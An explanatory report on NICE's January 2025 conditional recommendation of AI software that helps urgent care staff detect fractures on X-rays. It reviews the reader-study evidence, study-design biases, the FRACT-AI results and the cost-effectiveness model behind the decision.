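# NICE's early value assessment of AI fracture detection on X-rays in urgent care

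## What NICE assessed and what it decided

On 14 January 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use, gave conditional permission for four artificial intelligence (AI) products that help staff find fractures on X-rays. Urgent care centres may use them for two years while the makers collect more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) permits Rayvolve and TechCare Alert for people of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture for people aged two and over. It limits a fifth product, qMSK, to research in adults.

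The assessment covered people with a suspected fracture for whom staff request an X-ray in urgent care, which includes emergency departments, urgent treatment centres and minor injuries units. England has about 1.8 million fractures a year and around 250,000 hospital admissions for them, according to NICE's scope for the assessment, *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024). Most of these fractures are non-complex, meaning a local hospital can usually manage them without a specialist centre. Doctors normally start with a plain X-ray for non-complex fractures, but usually send patients with complex ones, such as severe pelvic fractures, for a CT scan.

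### From triage to the definitive report

Someone who comes in with a painful wrist first sees a nurse, a doctor or an advanced clinical practitioner (an experienced nurse or other professional with further training), who examines the injury and requests an X-ray. A diagnostic radiographer takes the X-ray and, in some centres, comments on what it appears to show. The first person to read it is an emergency nurse practitioner, an advanced clinical practitioner, a physiotherapist or an emergency doctor. They are not radiology specialists, and their experience varies a good deal. They choose the treatment based on that reading, which may be advice, a cast, surgery or a further scan, and many patients go home.

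A radiologist or reporting radiographer (a radiographer trained to issue formal reports) later examines the same X-ray and writes the definitive report. If this report identifies a fracture that the first reader missed, the emergency team has to call the patient back. Some centres produce the report the same day, and others take days or weeks. Urgency does little to shorten the wait because most centres report X-rays in the order they arrive, according to clinical experts cited in NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures in on X-rays* (2024), the papers for the committee that made the decision.

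NICE's guideline on non-complex fractures recommends closing this gap by issuing the definitive report before the patient leaves, which is known as hot reporting. Where a centre manages this, a specialist can catch a missed fracture while the patient is still in the building, and software that helps the first reader has less to add. The software's value to a given hospital therefore depends heavily on whether it has hot reporting, but it is unclear how many centres do, and NICE gives no count in the guidance. There, NICE reports the view of clinical experts that hot reporting "is not always possible". One respondent to the draft wrote that many UK centres already do it and that AI would be surplus there. In *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*, its published replies to comments on the draft, NICE more strongly describes hot reporting as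 "rarely possible" and gives this as its reason for not using it as a comparator.

NICE estimates that diagnosis of fractures on X-rays is missed or delayed in around 3% to 10% of cases, citing a 2022 paper by Kuo and colleagues. The Royal Osteoporosis Society, a charity, asked who had made these errors. NICE replied by quoting the sentence from Kuo, which does not separate errors by urgent care staff from errors by specialists, so the range is only a rough guide to what happens at the first reading. NICE also cites a 2019 study by Hussain and colleagues, who found that fractures were the condition most often involved in diagnostic errors in emergency departments. Of 1,007 such errors, 437 (about 43%, though the guidance gives 44%) came from an inappropriate response to imaging. Software that reads X-rays can do little about the other errors, because it is used only after someone has decided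 to take an X-ray.

A missed fracture can lead to pain, lost function, longer treatment and, in the worst cases, death. Clinical experts told NICE that missed fractures matter clinically in the hip, the scaphoid (a small bone in the wrist) and the Lisfranc joints of the midfoot. They also said that staff typically miss subtle fractures, which tend not to need any specific treatment. The number of extra fractures found is therefore a poor measure of harm avoided.

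Fractures are missed partly because emergency departments are crowded and full of interruptions, fewer staff work at night, and the screens may be poor. One respondent to the consultation wrote that their hospital's emergency department had no diagnostic-quality screens and that training in reading X-rays seemed "very scant", and argued for fixing those problems before turning to AI. NICE answered that facilities and training were outside the scope of the assessment.

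### Where the software comes in

All five products work from X-rays in the hospital's existing image archive, the picture archiving and communications system (PACS), which stores them in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. The software analyses each image with an algorithm the company trained on earlier X-rays and returns its findings to the person reading the X-ray. BoneView, RBfracture and TechCare Alert draw boxes around suspicious areas and add a summary. RBfracture uses a solid box for findings with a high confidence score and a dashed box for those with a low score, and a red dot on its summary report flags any positive finding. Rayvolve places its results among the images of the same examination. BoneView and RBfracture can reject images of body parts they do not cover, while TechCare Alert either attaches a warning to a problem image or leaves it unanalysed and gives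 the reason. NICE took these descriptions from the manufacturers and experts and did not evaluate them independently.

The software cannot be used to interpret X-rays alone, because the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, the UK rules on medical use of radiation, require a trained person to evaluate each one. Clinical experts said this person remains responsible for the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. X-rays also still receive a definitive report. NICE therefore compared urgent care staff with and without the software, and did not assess whether it could replace a radiologist.

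This position in the pathway limits the workload that the products can relieve. When the draft appeared, Mark Chapman, NICE's director of healthtech, said that vacancy rates among radiologists and radiographers were high and that they needed help with their workload (Digital Health, *NICE recommends use of AI to detect broken bones on X-rays*, 2024). Yet NICE told the Royal Osteoporosis Society that AI would not affect demand for definitive reporting, since a specialist still has to report every X-ray. Savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer patients returning with a fracture that the first reader missed.

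### The five products

NICE assessed only products that had the appropriate regulatory approval, fell within a priority area, and were already in NHS use or due for uptake within six months. The Society and College of Radiographers suspected that hospitals were testing other tools and asked for advice on those. NICE replied that the guidance covers only the products it names.

The table gives the details as they stood in the final guidance. CE marking is the European declaration that a device meets the legal requirements, and class IIb is a higher risk class than class IIa. The appendicular skeleton is the limbs, shoulder girdle and pelvis.

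| Product | Maker | Device class | Body regions | Permitted ages | Other findings detected | NICE's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Gleamer | IIa | Appendicular skeleton, ribs, thoracic and lumbar spine | 2 years and over | Dislocation, effusion (excess fluid), bone lesion | Conditional use |
| Rayvolve | AZmed | IIa | Appendicular skeleton, ribs | Any age | Dislocation, joint effusion; in the chest: collapsed lung, enlarged heart, fluid around or in the lungs, consolidation, nodule | Conditional use |
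| RBfracture | Radiobotics | IIa | Appendicular skeleton, ribs | 2 years and over | Effusion of the knee and elbow, fat and blood in the knee joint | Conditional use |
| TechCare Alert | Milvue | IIa | Appendicular skeleton, ribs | Any age | Dislocation, elbow effusion, fluid around the lungs, lung opacity or nodule, collapsed lung | Conditional use |
| qMSK | Qure.ai | IIb | Appendicular skeleton, ribs | Adults | None listed | Research only |

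Radiobotics did not train RBfracture on chronic or healed fractures, so the software is not intended for assessing suspected physical abuse of children, where old injuries matter. Only BoneView covers any part of the spine.

qMSK fell short for want of evidence. The external assessment group (EAG), the academic team that reviewed the studies for NICE, found 16 that met its criteria, and none of them compared clinicians reading X-rays with and without qMSK. The committee had no bad result in front of it, simply no result of the kind it needed. The bar for the others was not high. Eight studies dealt with BoneView and five with RBfracture, but Rayvolve and TechCare Alert had one study each, plus a joint one that also included BoneView. Hospitals can still take part in research on qMSK if the money comes from the company, a research budget or non-core NHS funds.

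Ownership has changed since the decision. DeepHealth (2026) announced on 2 March 2026 that its parent, the American imaging company RadNet, had bought Gleamer and placed it in DeepHealth. On the same day Radiobotics and the Geneva company Medimaps announced a merger, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI musculoskeletal imaging medtechs Medimaps and Radiobotics pen merger deal*. Product names have changed less, but AZmed (2026) now calls its fracture tool the AZtrauma module of the Rayvolve AI Suite, while a letter from the US regulator, the FDA (2026), still lists the device as Rayvolve. A hospital checking a supplier's quote against the guidance may need to know both names.

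### What conditional use means

An early value assessment is a rapid review of technologies that look promising and could meet an unmet need in the NHS, but that still have limited evidence. NICE launched the process in 2022. The committee considers whether a product could plausibly work well enough and give value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it while better data are collected. NICE sets a higher standard for routine use, which requires enough evidence of benefit and value for money to justify making a technology available across the NHS. NICE has since renamed the process, and its *HealthTech programme manual* (2025) describes conditional recommendations of this type under the heading of early use.

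Accounts from outside NICE can easily leave out this distinction. For example, Radiobotics' company description on Business Wire refers to "NICE approval for use in urgent care settings" without mentioning a condition or a time limit.

Centres may use the four products only if the companies are generating the evidence listed in NICE's evidence generation plan. The products must also have the appropriate regulatory approval, including approval under NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a baseline check of matters such as clinical safety, data protection and cyber security. CE marking alone is not enough. The companies must confirm that data collection agreements are in place and report to NICE every year that the work is on course. If they do not, NICE may withdraw the guidance. After two years, the companies submit their results and NICE decides whether the NHS can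 adopt the products routinely. Counted from publication, the two years end in January 2027.

Hospitals need a local protocol for cases where the clinician and the software disagree. The committee also said that staff should tell patients that AI is in use and what part it plays. NICE advises centres to consider that its recommendation may change when they negotiate contracts and licence fees. A centre that signs for five years could end up paying for a product that NICE no longer supports.

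### From draft to final guidance

NICE issued the scope in July 2024 and published the final guidance about six months later, on 14 January 2025. In between, the committee met on 18 September and the draft went out for consultation on 22 October. NICE first numbered the guidance HTE20 and later moved it to a new series as HTG739, without changing the recommendations (NICE, *Overview*, 2025).

NICE kept its main decision after consultation but changed some of the terms. The consultation draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024), already recommended the same four products for conditional use, limited qMSK to research and set a two-year evidence period. One respondent objected that there was a serious lack of unbiased prospective evidence and that none of the studies came from the UK. NICE acknowledged the limitations but considered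 the risk of using the products in the meantime to be low. In the final version, NICE added a DTAC requirement and, after two respondents raised the matter, a warning that the benefits may be lower in centres that practise hot reporting. The draft promised a review "within 3 years", while the final version ties the review to the end of the evidence period. NICE also added a note that staff would refer suspected physical abuse to radiology whether or not they used AI.

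The largest change was to Rayvolve's age range, which went from adults only to any age. The Society and College of Radiographers had asked what age counted as "adult", and NICE replied that it had revised the wording in line with updated information on what the products are for. The new range therefore reflects the product's stated indications, not new trial results in children. Of the two main Rayvolve studies before the committee, one included only adults and the other only people aged 15 or over. Separate accuracy figures for children existed only for BoneView and RBfracture, the two products that NICE restricts to patients aged two and over. In the United States, AZmed has clearance for its fracture module from the age of two. Under NICE's final guidance, clinicians can use Rayvolve for an injured one-year-old, but NICE cautions that the products may not suit some children and that evidence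 is limited for those under two.

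## Reader studies of missed fractures and false alarms

Almost all of NICE's evidence in 2024 on the accuracy of these products came from reader studies. In a reader study, researchers ask clinicians whether each X-ray from a hospital archive shows a fracture, with and without the software's output on screen. The answers don't affect any patient's treatment. Researchers compare them with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct, which usually comes from two or three experienced radiologists.

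Reader studies report sensitivity and specificity as percentages. Sensitivity is the share of fractures that the reader detects, so a reader with a sensitivity of 75% misses one fracture in four. Specificity is the share of patients without a fracture whom the reader clears, so a specificity of 90% means that one in ten of these patients gets a false alarm. Readers can raise their sensitivity by calling more X-rays positive, but this usually lowers their specificity. The software involves the same trade-off, because it marks a fracture only above a set confidence threshold.

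When a clinician reads the same X-ray twice, memory can affect the second answer. Many research teams therefore leave a gap, known as a washout period, between the two readings. The EAG considered a month long enough.

### The studies NICE had in 2024

NICE's external assessment group, based at the University of Exeter, screened 1,343 titles and abstracts and included 16 studies, half of which looked only at BoneView. None of the 16 took place in the UK. Twelve included European sites, five included American sites and one was in Singapore. Only three gave separate results for people who work in emergency care.

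The EAG chose six key studies from these. Duron (2021) and Nguyen (2022) covered BoneView, Bachmann (2024) covered RBfracture, Fu (2024) covered Rayvolve, and a 2020 French document that the EAG lists as "Suite" covered TechCare Alert. Bousson (2023) compared BoneView, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert. Where a study had several groups of readers, the table shows the group most similar to urgent care staff.

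| Study | Product | Readers | Examinations (share with a fracture) | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duron | BoneView | 6 emergency physicians | 600 (50%) | 61.3% | 74.3% | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| Bachmann | RBfracture | 4 emergency trainees | 340 (49%) | 74% | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Fu | Rayvolve | 8 emergency physicians | 186 (unclear) | 79.2% | 93.8% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
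| Suite | TechCare Alert | 4 junior radiologists | 620 (41%) | 92% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Nguyen | BoneView | 5 radiology residents, 3 paediatric radiologists | 300 (50%) | 73.2% | 82.7% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| Bousson | BoneView | 6 radiology residents | 1,500 (22%) | Not measured | 91.3% | Not measured | 90.5% |
| Bousson | Rayvolve | The same 6 residents | The same 1,500 | Not measured | 92.6% | Not measured | 70.4% |
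| Bousson | TechCare Alert | The same 6 residents | The same 1,500 | Not measured | 90.2% | Not measured | 92.5% |

With the software, the share of fractures that emergency staff found rose by 9 to 15 percentage points in the three studies that tested them. False alarms fell by almost two thirds among the emergency physicians in Duron's study and slightly among the trainees in Bachmann's, but barely changed in Fu's.

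Duron's team tested 12 readers, half of them radiologists, on X-rays of 600 French adults, leaving out obvious fractures. Each reader saw some images with BoneView and others without it. Detection improved most for hand fractures, from 59.6% unaided to 80.2% with BoneView across all readers, but only 44 patients had a hand fracture.

The 15 readers in Bachmann's study included two trauma nurses, whose results matter because nurses are often the first to read an X-ray in urgent care. RBfracture raised their sensitivity from 58% to 70% and their specificity from 60% to 67%. Even with the software, they missed three fractures in ten and raised a false alarm for a third of the patients who had none. The study, *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs*, reports in its abstract that sensitivity across all readers rose most for non-obvious fractures, from 60% to 71%.

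TechCare Alert had the weakest evidence. All eight readers in the Suite study were radiologists, and the four senior ones scored the same with and without the software. The juniors scored three points higher with it, but this could partly reflect easier images, because the readers saw different X-rays with and without the software. The EAG marked the study down because it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and used a single radiologist's original report as the reference standard.

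Bousson's team avoided one common weakness by taking consecutive cases, 1,500 examinations of 1,210 people aged 15 or over. But the residents never read the X-rays without AI, so the study cannot show whether any product helped them. Among the 1,174 examinations without a fracture, Rayvolve produced 348 false alarms, BoneView 112 and TechCare Alert 88. The EAG thought that Rayvolve's algorithm prioritised avoiding missed fractures over avoiding false alarms. It later used Bousson's figures in its economic model, but warned against ranking the products on this evidence.

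### Results for children

Nguyen's study covered 300 patients aged 2 to 21. BoneView helped most with hand and wrist fractures, where sensitivity rose from 68.8% to 87.1%. For Salter-Harris fractures, which run through the growth plate of a child's bone, sensitivity rose from 81.0% to 92.3%, but the study included only about 21 of them.

The readers looked at each X-ray without BoneView and then immediately again with it, so some of the gain may have come from the second look rather than from the software. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, a 2025 systematic review, judged the study to be at high risk of bias.

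Among the 98 children in Bachmann's sample, RBfracture raised sensitivity across all 15 readers from 78% to 89% and specificity from 77% to 80%. A third study, Oppenheimer (2023), included only six children's examinations with a fracture, and the radiology resident found all six both with and without BoneView. NICE had no results for children from a group of only less experienced readers.

### Reading time

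BoneView shortened reading times by 2.6 to 13 seconds per X-ray across four studies, and Rayvolve shortened them by 7 seconds in one. Bachmann's team found no significant difference with RBfracture. Times varied widely within every study, and the EAG doubted that the researchers had all measured them the same way.

Even these small time savings may not carry over to a hospital. Clinical experts told the EAG that staff should ideally form their own view of the X-ray before looking at the software's result, partly to keep up their skill at reading X-rays. This would take longer than reading the X-ray without the software.

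### How the study designs affect the results

Nine of the 16 studies, including those by Duron, Bachmann and Nguyen, used case-control sampling, in which researchers selected X-rays so that a fixed share, typically half, showed a fracture. The share among patients who come in with a suspected fracture is likely to be much lower, and was 22% in Bousson's consecutive examinations. The higher share in the studies makes a positive reading look more reliable than it would be in practice. At the accuracy Duron's emergency physicians achieved with BoneView, about 96% of positive readings would be correct if half the patients had a fracture, but only about 85% if a fifth did. Leaving out obvious fractures, as Duron's team did, can also make the gain in sensitivity from AI look larger, because readers would find those fractures without it.

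Unaided readers were also less accurate than the EAG's clinical advisers expected. Their median sensitivity was 72% across 11 studies, so they missed about 28% of fractures. If NHS staff miss fewer than these readers did, the products will have fewer left to find and will prevent fewer missed fractures than the studies suggest.

The readers probably scored low partly because they had only the X-ray. A nurse in a minor injuries unit knows how the patient fell and where it hurts, and can examine the wrist again or ask a colleague. Unaided readers probably do worse without that information, and a box drawn around the suspicious area partly makes up for its absence, so the studies probably exaggerate the benefit of AI. The EAG added that readers may take less care when they know their answers will not affect anyone. On the other hand, Duron's and Nguyen's readers had no time limit, and staff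 who are tired or interrupted might gain more from the software than people reading at their own pace.

Testing the software with radiologists instead of urgent care staff probably underestimates its benefit. Radiologists already find most fractures, as the Suite study illustrates, so the software has less to add. An exception was Canoni-Meynet (2022), in which a senior radiologist's sensitivity rose from 70% to 88% with BoneView.

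That result has a different problem, because the researchers used BoneView's output to help set the reference standard. Bousson's team also included AI results in theirs, as did Yogendra in an unpublished study, and the EAG could not tell whether Oppenheimer had done so. This biases the results in favour of AI, because if the software marks a fracture that is not there and the mark influences the reference diagnosis, a reader who agrees with the software is scored as correct and one who disagrees is scored as having missed a fracture.

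The EAG also preferred per-patient results, which most of the studies reported. Counted this way, a reader who spots one of two broken bones gets full credit, so sensitivity may be overestimated.

### Why the EAG did not pool the results

The EAG considered combining the studies of each product into one estimate, called a meta-analysis, but decided against it because the results differed too much, for reasons it could not explain. Unaided sensitivity ranged from 31% to 93%. Among emergency physicians, it was 61.3% in Duron and 79.2% in Fu.

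The EAG tried grouping readers by experience, but senior readers did not always do better than junior ones, which suggested that some were in the wrong group. Job titles from other countries were hard to match to NHS grades. The mix of fractures varied between studies, and only three studies stated which version of the software they had used. None reported the software's threshold in a form that allowed comparison, so two studies of the same product may have tested it at different settings.

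The EAG concluded that the evidence could not support even an approximate estimate of accuracy in the intended use, though it did see a general trend towards fewer missed fractures, with little or no change in false alarms. It kept this conclusion when it published its review in the journal *Health Technology Assessment* in May 2026. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis from the same year, also notes that reported accuracy varies widely between studies.

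Every group of readers still missed some fractures when using the software. The worst result came from a small Belgian study by Dell-Aria (2024), which included 32 fractures in patients who needed further imaging. A radiologist with less than five years' experience missed 22 of them unaided and 14 with BoneView. False alarms rose from two to four among 19 patients without a fracture. The EAG thought the software could be most useful for these less obvious fractures.

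### FRACT-AI and a newer European study

When the committee met, NICE listed FRACT-AI as an ongoing study of BoneView. Because it was run in England, it could begin to fill the gap in UK evidence. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* (Novak, Hollowday and colleagues, 2024) sets out the study's plan, and its listed author affiliations include Gleamer, BoneView's maker. The researchers chose 500 X-rays from Oxford's hospitals, half of them with a fracture. Two senior musculoskeletal radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements.

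The 18 readers included one junior, one mid-career and one senior reader from each of six professions: emergency medicine, orthopaedic surgery, radiology, reporting radiography, physiotherapy and emergency nursing. They read all the X-rays without BoneView and then, at least four weeks later, with it. ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024), the study's entry in a public register, specifies adult X-rays only. The results appeared in the register on 15 January 2026, a year after the guidance came out, and the entry listed no journal article reporting them at that point.

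According to the results file, sensitivity for fractures rose from 81.5% to 85.5% per case, a gain of 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). Specificity rose from 84.2% to 90.9%, a gain of 6.7 points (3.3 to 10.3). The false alarm rate therefore fell by more than the missed fracture rate, contrary to the trend the EAG had seen. Average reading time was 43.0 seconds without BoneView and 42.5 seconds with it.

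Sensitivity per image did not improve (61.1% without BoneView and 59.4% with it), while specificity rose from 91.4% to 94.8%. A case usually includes X-rays taken from different angles, such as a front and a side view of a wrist. Finding the fracture on one view is enough when results are counted per case. Counting per image scores each view separately, so a reader who marks the fracture on the front view but not the side view has one success and one miss.

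Readers may have stopped marking views once they had found the fracture, which would explain why they scored below BoneView's own 70.8% per image even when they could see its output. The per-image change also has a wide confidence interval, from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a real improvement is still possible. The per-case figure matters more for the patient, since one clear view is enough to start treatment, but it may not reflect a second fracture that the reader overlooked.

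The pooled figures are the safest to use. In the breakdown by profession, emergency nurse practitioners and physiotherapists have the same sensitivity and specificity as each other to one decimal place, both with and without AI, which looks like a copying error. The final number of participants also differs, at 16 in the register and 18 in the results.

FRACT-AI provided evidence from English hospitals and included the professions that read X-rays in urgent care, but a third of its readers were radiologists or reporting radiographers. It again used a half-and-half sample of stored X-rays. Because all the readers read without AI first, practice could account for part of the improvement.

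A more recent study of RBfracture used consecutive cases instead of a half-and-half sample. Ruitenbeek's team published it in the journal *Radiology* in August, and AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) describes the results. The study included 1,500 cases from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and 12 radiologists and emergency physicians each read 500 from their own hospital. Sensitivity rose by 11 points with RBfracture, and specificity barely changed. Case-control sampling therefore cannot fully explain the large gains in earlier studies.

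The study closely matches the plan in *Protocol for the AutoRayValid-RBfracture Study*, by Ruitenbeek, Egnell and colleagues. Three of the protocol's 12 authors worked for Radiobotics. The team also found that performance can differ between hospitals. On its own, RBfracture detected 75% of hand and wrist fractures at one site and more than 90% at the other two.

### What the percentages mean for 1,000 patients

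Suppose 1,000 people come to urgent care with a suspected fracture and 200 of them have one, a share close to that in Bousson's study. The number of missed fractures is 200 times the proportion of fractures that readers miss. The number of false alarms is 800 times the proportion of patients without a fracture whom readers wrongly flag.

| Source of the accuracy figures | Missed without AI | Missed with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
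|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duron, emergency physicians | 77 | 51 | 75 | 27 |
| FRACT-AI, all readers, per case | 37 | 29 | 126 | 73 |

BoneView prevents about 26 missed fractures on Duron's figures and 8 on FRACT-AI's. Most of the difference arises because FRACT-AI's readers missed fewer than half as many fractures without the software, so there were fewer misses for it to correct.

The results for false alarms are closer, with 48 fewer on Duron's figures and just over 50 fewer on FRACT-AI's. On FRACT-AI's figures, staff working without AI would tell 289 of the 1,000 patients that they had a fracture, and 56% of those patients would have one. With BoneView, staff would tell 244 patients that they had a fracture, and 70% would have one.

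## Cost, workload and safety in the model and the expert testimony

None of the 16 reader studies that the EAG reviewed followed patients past diagnosis to measure their recovery or the cost of their care, and the EAG found no published economic evaluation of any of the products. It therefore built its own model to test whether the software could plausibly be worth its price. NICE's committee papers describe the model in detail, although NICE redacted the prices and most of the results for RBfracture and TechCare Alert.

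### How the model works

The model is a decision tree, which divides patients into groups and gives each group a cost and a health outcome. The EAG made separate trees for the wrist and hand, the ankle and foot, and the hip, because treatment and recovery differ greatly between them.

Each tree starts with people who have a suspected fracture and divides them by prevalence, the share who have one. The EAG used 30.9% for the wrist and hand, 24.1% for the ankle and foot, and 21.7% for the hip. The tree then uses sensitivity to divide patients with a fracture into correct and wrong diagnoses, and specificity to do the same for those without one.

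This produces four groups, and the EAG estimated the later costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for each. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as less than one. The table shows the figures per patient over one year for the ankle and foot, six months for the wrist and hand, and the rest of the patient's life for the hip.

| Result of the first reading | Ankle or foot | Wrist or hand | Hip |
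|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture found | £1,837; 0.722 QALYs | £986; 0.346 QALYs | £57,471; 9.275 QALYs |
| Fracture missed | £1,986; 0.697 QALYs | £1,056; 0.329 QALYs | £57,961; 9.268 QALYs |
| No fracture, correctly cleared | £0; 0.796 QALYs | £654; 0.393 QALYs | £0; 10.751 QALYs |
| No fracture, false alarm | £1,837; 0.796 QALYs | £719; 0.393 QALYs | £57,471; 10.751 QALYs |

The EAG assumed that people with a missed fracture return within two to four weeks, get the right diagnosis and then recover about as well as other patients. A missed hip fracture therefore costs only £490 more than one found at once. Wrongly diagnosing a hip fracture costs far more, because the EAG assumed that the patient has surgery and incurs the same lifetime costs as someone with a real fracture.

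The first visit and the X-ray cost the same with or without AI, so the EAG left them out and added only the price of the scan, meaning the fee for each X-ray the software analyses. It then calculated the incremental net health benefit:

Incremental net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ £20,000)

The £20,000 is the lower end of the range NICE normally accepts as the price of one QALY. A positive result means the software produces more health than the NHS could buy elsewhere with the same money. If a scan costs £1 and nothing else changes, it must gain 1 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00005 QALYs to break even, which is about 26 minutes of full health. The required gain is so small that the result depends almost entirely on the costs after the diagnosis.

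### Results and the effect of false hip alarms

BoneView, RBfracture and TechCare Alert had a positive net health benefit on average, and Rayvolve had a negative one. Most of the 95% confidence intervals crossed zero, so the products with a positive average might still have no benefit. The table shows the two products whose results NICE published.

| Site | Cost per patient without AI | Cost with BoneView | Net health benefit of BoneView (95% interval) | Cost with Rayvolve | Net health benefit of Rayvolve (95% interval) |
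|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle and foot | £634 | £638 | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.006) | £903 | −0.012 (−0.018 to −0.007) |
| Wrist and hand | £768 | £763 | 0.001 (−0.001 to 0.002) | £770 | 0.001 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| Hip | £18,363 | £16,762 | 0.080 (−0.010 to 0.179) | £25,806 | −0.372 (−0.481 to −0.259) |
| All three | £7,486 | £6,870 | 0.032 (−0.003 to 0.072) | £10,454 | −0.148 (−0.207 to −0.096) |

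Nearly all of BoneView's benefit is financial. It saves £616 per patient, which is equivalent to 0.031 QALYs at £20,000 per QALY, while the direct health gain is only about 0.001 QALYs.

Almost all of that saving comes from avoiding false alarms at the hip. In the model, staff using BoneView raise about 27 fewer false alarms per 1,000 people with a suspected hip fracture than staff without it. Each false alarm costs £57,471, so this saves nearly £1.6 million. Staff using BoneView also find about 38 more hip fractures, but this saves only around £18,000.

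Clinical experts told the committee that a false alarm was highly unlikely to lead to surgery, because doctors would usually request a CT or MRI scan if in doubt. NICE accepts in its guidance that the model overestimated the costs of false alarms, as the EAG had acknowledged in its report.

The EAG probably also overestimated the share of patients with a suspected hip fracture. It assumed 38.5% of the patients in the model had one, based on advice about how common each type is among confirmed fractures. In Bousson's consecutive examinations, the pelvis and hip made up only 50 of the 782 X-rays of the three sites, or about 6%. With that share, the average saving from hips would fall from about £616 to about £100 per patient. Minor injuries units rarely see suspected hip fractures, so they could expect little of this saving.

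The EAG also had to guess the accuracy figures for hips, because neither source study reported hips separately. It used the results for all fractures, with a sensitivity of 74% for unaided staff. But its review had found that unaided readers were already good at detecting hip fractures, which leaves less for the software to improve.

The committee thought the model erred in the other direction on missed fractures. A two-week delay can allow new bone to form around a broken wrist, so the patient needs a different operation. A missed ankle fracture may require surgery as well as a cast or brace. Patients can also injure themselves further, or go to a GP or physiotherapist instead of the emergency department. The EAG had no data on these consequences and included little beyond a short period of pain and the cost of another visit.

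Correcting these two errors would affect the products differently. Counting the full harm of missed fractures would improve the case for all four products, because all of them raised sensitivity. Reducing the cost of false hip alarms would shrink both BoneView's saving and Rayvolve's loss.

### Rayvolve and the mixing of studies

Rayvolve did badly because the EAG used Bousson's figures, which gave it a specificity of 67% to 75%, depending on the site, compared with the 87% the EAG used for staff without AI. AZmed objected that Bousson's team had tested an outdated version of the algorithm. The committee then considered Fu's study, in which Rayvolve improved sensitivity and barely changed specificity, and concluded that Rayvolve could be cost effective too.

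Another reason to doubt the negative result is that, for BoneView, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert, the model compares different readers looking at different patients. Bousson's radiology residents never read the X-rays without AI, so the EAG took its unaided figures from the emergency trainees in Bachmann's study. Some of the software's apparent effect may therefore come from the residents' training or the mix of injuries. Only RBfracture had figures with and without AI from the same readers.

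In Fu, emergency physicians using Rayvolve had a specificity of 85.3%. If the EAG had compared this with the unaided specificity of 87% in Bachmann, Rayvolve would have appeared to cause extra false alarms, at a cost of about £765 for each suspected hip fracture. A comparison with the same physicians working unaided would have shown no extra false alarms.

The EAG tested the uncertainty with an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, it combined the highest accuracy any study had found for unaided readers with the lowest for each product. For ankle and foot fractures, for example, BoneView's sensitivity fell from 94% to 71%, and unaided staff's sensitivity rose from 74% to 83%. The EAG confirmed in the 2026 version of its review for NICE that no product had a positive net health benefit in this scenario.

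Gleamer complained that these scenarios favoured products with only one study, because a single study gives no range of results to pick a low figure from. The EAG agreed that the scenarios could bias the comparison for or against such products and repeated its advice not to rank the products.

### The price of a scan and the cost of setting up

The EAG assumed the £1 per scan for BoneView and Rayvolve because it had no prices for them. NICE nevertheless tells hospitals to make sure they pay a similar amount. Changes of less than £3 per scan made little difference to the results, which is unsurprising given the modelled savings of hundreds of pounds per patient.

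Setting up the software can cost much more than the scans. Hospitals need time from their IT staff and may have to pay the supplier of their image archive to connect it. Experts put these costs at £1,200 to £120,000, depending on the centre. Staff also have to collect data on how the product performs once it is in use.

The EAG tested a one-off cost of £50,000 and found that it hardly affected the results. Spread over five years at the model's 1,334 scans a year, £50,000 adds about £7.50 per scan and £120,000 adds about £18. If a hospital stopped using the software after the two-year evidence period, £120,000 would add about £45 per scan. These amounts are small compared with a saving of £616, but they could determine whether the technology saves money at all if the true saving is only a few pounds.

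### Recalls, repeat visits and referrals

NICE expected better first readings to lead to fewer patients returning with a missed fracture, fewer recalls after the definitive report and fewer unnecessary referrals to fracture clinics. No study had measured any of these. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* describes fewer recalls and repeat visits as a possible effect and provides a spreadsheet in which hospitals can enter their own figures.

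The only evidence on workload was reading times. The EAG calculated that saving 10 seconds per X-ray would be worth 13.9p if a junior doctor read it and 30.3p if a consultant did, which made no real difference to the model. But if staff first read the X-ray unaided, as experts recommend, each extra minute of a junior doctor's time would cost about 83p, nearly as much as the notional cost of the scan.

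The Society of Radiographers, a trade union and professional body, supported the use of the software but said in its submission that it did not appear to have reduced workload stresses so far, and had perhaps increased them while hospitals introduced the products. Reporting radiographers had also told the Society that fracture clinics and orthopaedic teams had become busier in places that used AI. They said the software could mistake arthritis, infection, normal variation or an unusual patient position for a fracture, and that inexperienced staff working out of hours sometimes referred the patient anyway. These accounts are anecdotal, but they describe what happened in hospitals, which the reader studies could not.

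The committee thought the risk of extra referrals was low because false alarms had not increased in the studies. The EAG was less sure about the effect on workload. Staff often treat a suspected scaphoid fracture as real even when the X-ray looks clear, and examine the patient again two weeks later. Because the software still misses fractures, the EAG expected hospitals to keep such precautions and the appointments they require.

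In a later analysis, *Early budget impact analysis of AI*, Gregory, Boodhna and colleagues (2025) modelled adults with suspected wrist, ankle or hip fractures in England's emergency departments. They estimated that the software would prevent 21,674 return visits and 20,916 unnecessary fracture clinic referrals a year. In their model, the cost to the NHS would fall from £66.6 million to £63.0 million, a saving of about £3.6 million.

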